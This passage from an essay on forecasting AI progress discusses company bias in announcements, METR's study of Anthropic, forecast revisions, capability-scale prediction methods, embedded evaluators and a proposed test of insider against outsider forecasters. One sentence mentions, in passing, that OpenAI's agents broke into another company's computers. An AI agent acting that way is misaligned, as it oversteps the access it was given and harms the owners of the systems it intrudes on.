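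A forecaster can correct for a bias of known size, for example by adding a year to a company's predicted dates if they have always been a year too early. But companies have reason to exaggerate progress when they want investment and to play it down when they want to avoid regulation, so the right correction may change from one announcement to the next.

### When inside information comes out

METR's study of Anthropic gave outsiders unusually direct information about progress inside a company. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that the study implied AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. That was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

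In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that before 2029 a company would have AIs so good at research that it would rather keep them than the best human team. After METR's report, he and his co-authors changed their forecasts considerably, and all thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development.

Public information had also moved these forecasters' dates. They had pushed the dates later during 2025, but in April 2026 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought them forward, mainly because newly published time horizons were growing faster than the forecasters had assumed. Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

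A large revision shows that forecasters thought they had learned something, but it doesn't show that the new forecast is better. Mowshowitz doubted that METR's report should have surprised anyone, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already publicly described their internal pace of development. He thought people should have changed their minds months earlier. If he is right, outsiders had much of the information but didn't trust the companies that supplied it, and METR's access would have been valuable mainly because people trusted METR more.

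Data from inside AI companies can also suggest that progress is slower than forecast. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures released by OpenAI and Google about AI's work inside those companies. He argued that the tasks AI could reliably finish there were much shorter than the METR chart or *AI 2027* would suggest. Between June and October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems could finish 80% of the time also grew far more slowly than those forecasts implied. He used little data from Anthropic because it had not published comparable detail.

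Both accounts may be accurate, because Lifland and colleagues looked at how fast a whole company's models improved, while Naam looked at which everyday tasks another company's models could finish alone. An insider who had seen only one set of figures might have become more confident and less accurate.

### Predicting new tasks from old results

Outsiders can sometimes predict how an existing model will do on an untried task. In 2025, Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and their colleagues developed 18 scales for rating what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a subject. A language model rates each question on every scale. The model being studied also gets a level on each scale, roughly the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time.

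Suppose a model's level is 4 for reasoning and 2 for medical knowledge. It will probably fail a new question that demands level 2 reasoning and level 4 medical knowledge, even if it did well on average in earlier tests. A question with the demands reversed would be easy. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to make such predictions from the ratings and tested it on 15 language models. It predicted success on individual questions better than programs that used the questions' text, especially on kinds of task that were not in its training data.

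The method needs a record of which questions a model got right, but not the model's weights or knowledge of its training. Anyone who can run a released model can collect that record. The method can't give a model's levels on the scales before that model exists. It also predicts only whether a model will succeed at a task it has been given, so none of the scales would have shown that OpenAI's agents would break into another company's computers.

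### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who come from outside organisations but work inside an AI company with access to its unreleased systems. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #188* that the accord American AI companies signed at the White House that month also called for such evaluators. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that by November OpenAI had announced it would allow them in at least some form.

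Like METR during its study of Anthropic, these evaluators would have inside access to AI systems they didn't build. They would have less reason than the company to exaggerate. Because company engineers have both access and technical skill, the evaluators' forecasts could help separate the benefits of the two.

Engineers at a rival company are useful for the opposite reason, since they are builders without access. On the broadest reading of "able to build", which counts anyone with the necessary theory, some university researchers would belong with them. To settle whether insiders or builders forecast better, somebody could ask all four groups about the same unreleased model on the same day:

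| | Access to the model | Public information only |
|---|---|---|
| **Able to build such a model** | The company's own engineers | Engineers at a rival company |
| **Not able to build one** | Embedded evaluators | Outside forecasters |

If access matters, both groups in the first column should do better than those in the second. If skill matters, the groups in the top row should do better than those in the bottom row. The company's engineers might also beat everyone by more than either advantage would explain, which would be the best evidence yet for something like the builders-only claim. The test should also include a simple trend rule, given its results in the 2022 tournament.

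The participants would give probabilities for the model's scores, how often it would misbehave after release, and whether it would do certain things nobody asked for. They would submit their forecasts to a third party so that the company could keep its secrets until release. The company's engineers could still influence some results, for example by delaying the model, so most questions should be about things they can't easily change after the forecasts are submitted.

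The comparison would need many questions. Suppose the difference between two groups' Brier scores varies across questions with a standard deviation of 0.2. It would take about 64 independent questions to distinguish an average advantage of 0.05 from luck, and about 400 for an advantage of 0.02. Questions about one model are far from independent, since a model that is better than expected at programming will often be better at mathematics too, so the test would have to cover several models from several companies.

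A comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the expert panel, raised a possible problem with the wording of a question about slow, moderate and rapid progress. Respondents had to estimate what percentage of the panel would choose each description in 2030, but the institute reported their answers as the probability of each kind of progress. A respondent certain that 30% of the panel would choose "rapid" should have answered 30%, even if she thought rapid progress was impossible.

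A test of whether insiders forecast AI better than outsiders would require AI companies to let their engineers take part and let someone publish the scores. A company that tells investors it can predict where AI is going may not want to find out that its engineers forecast no better than outsiders.
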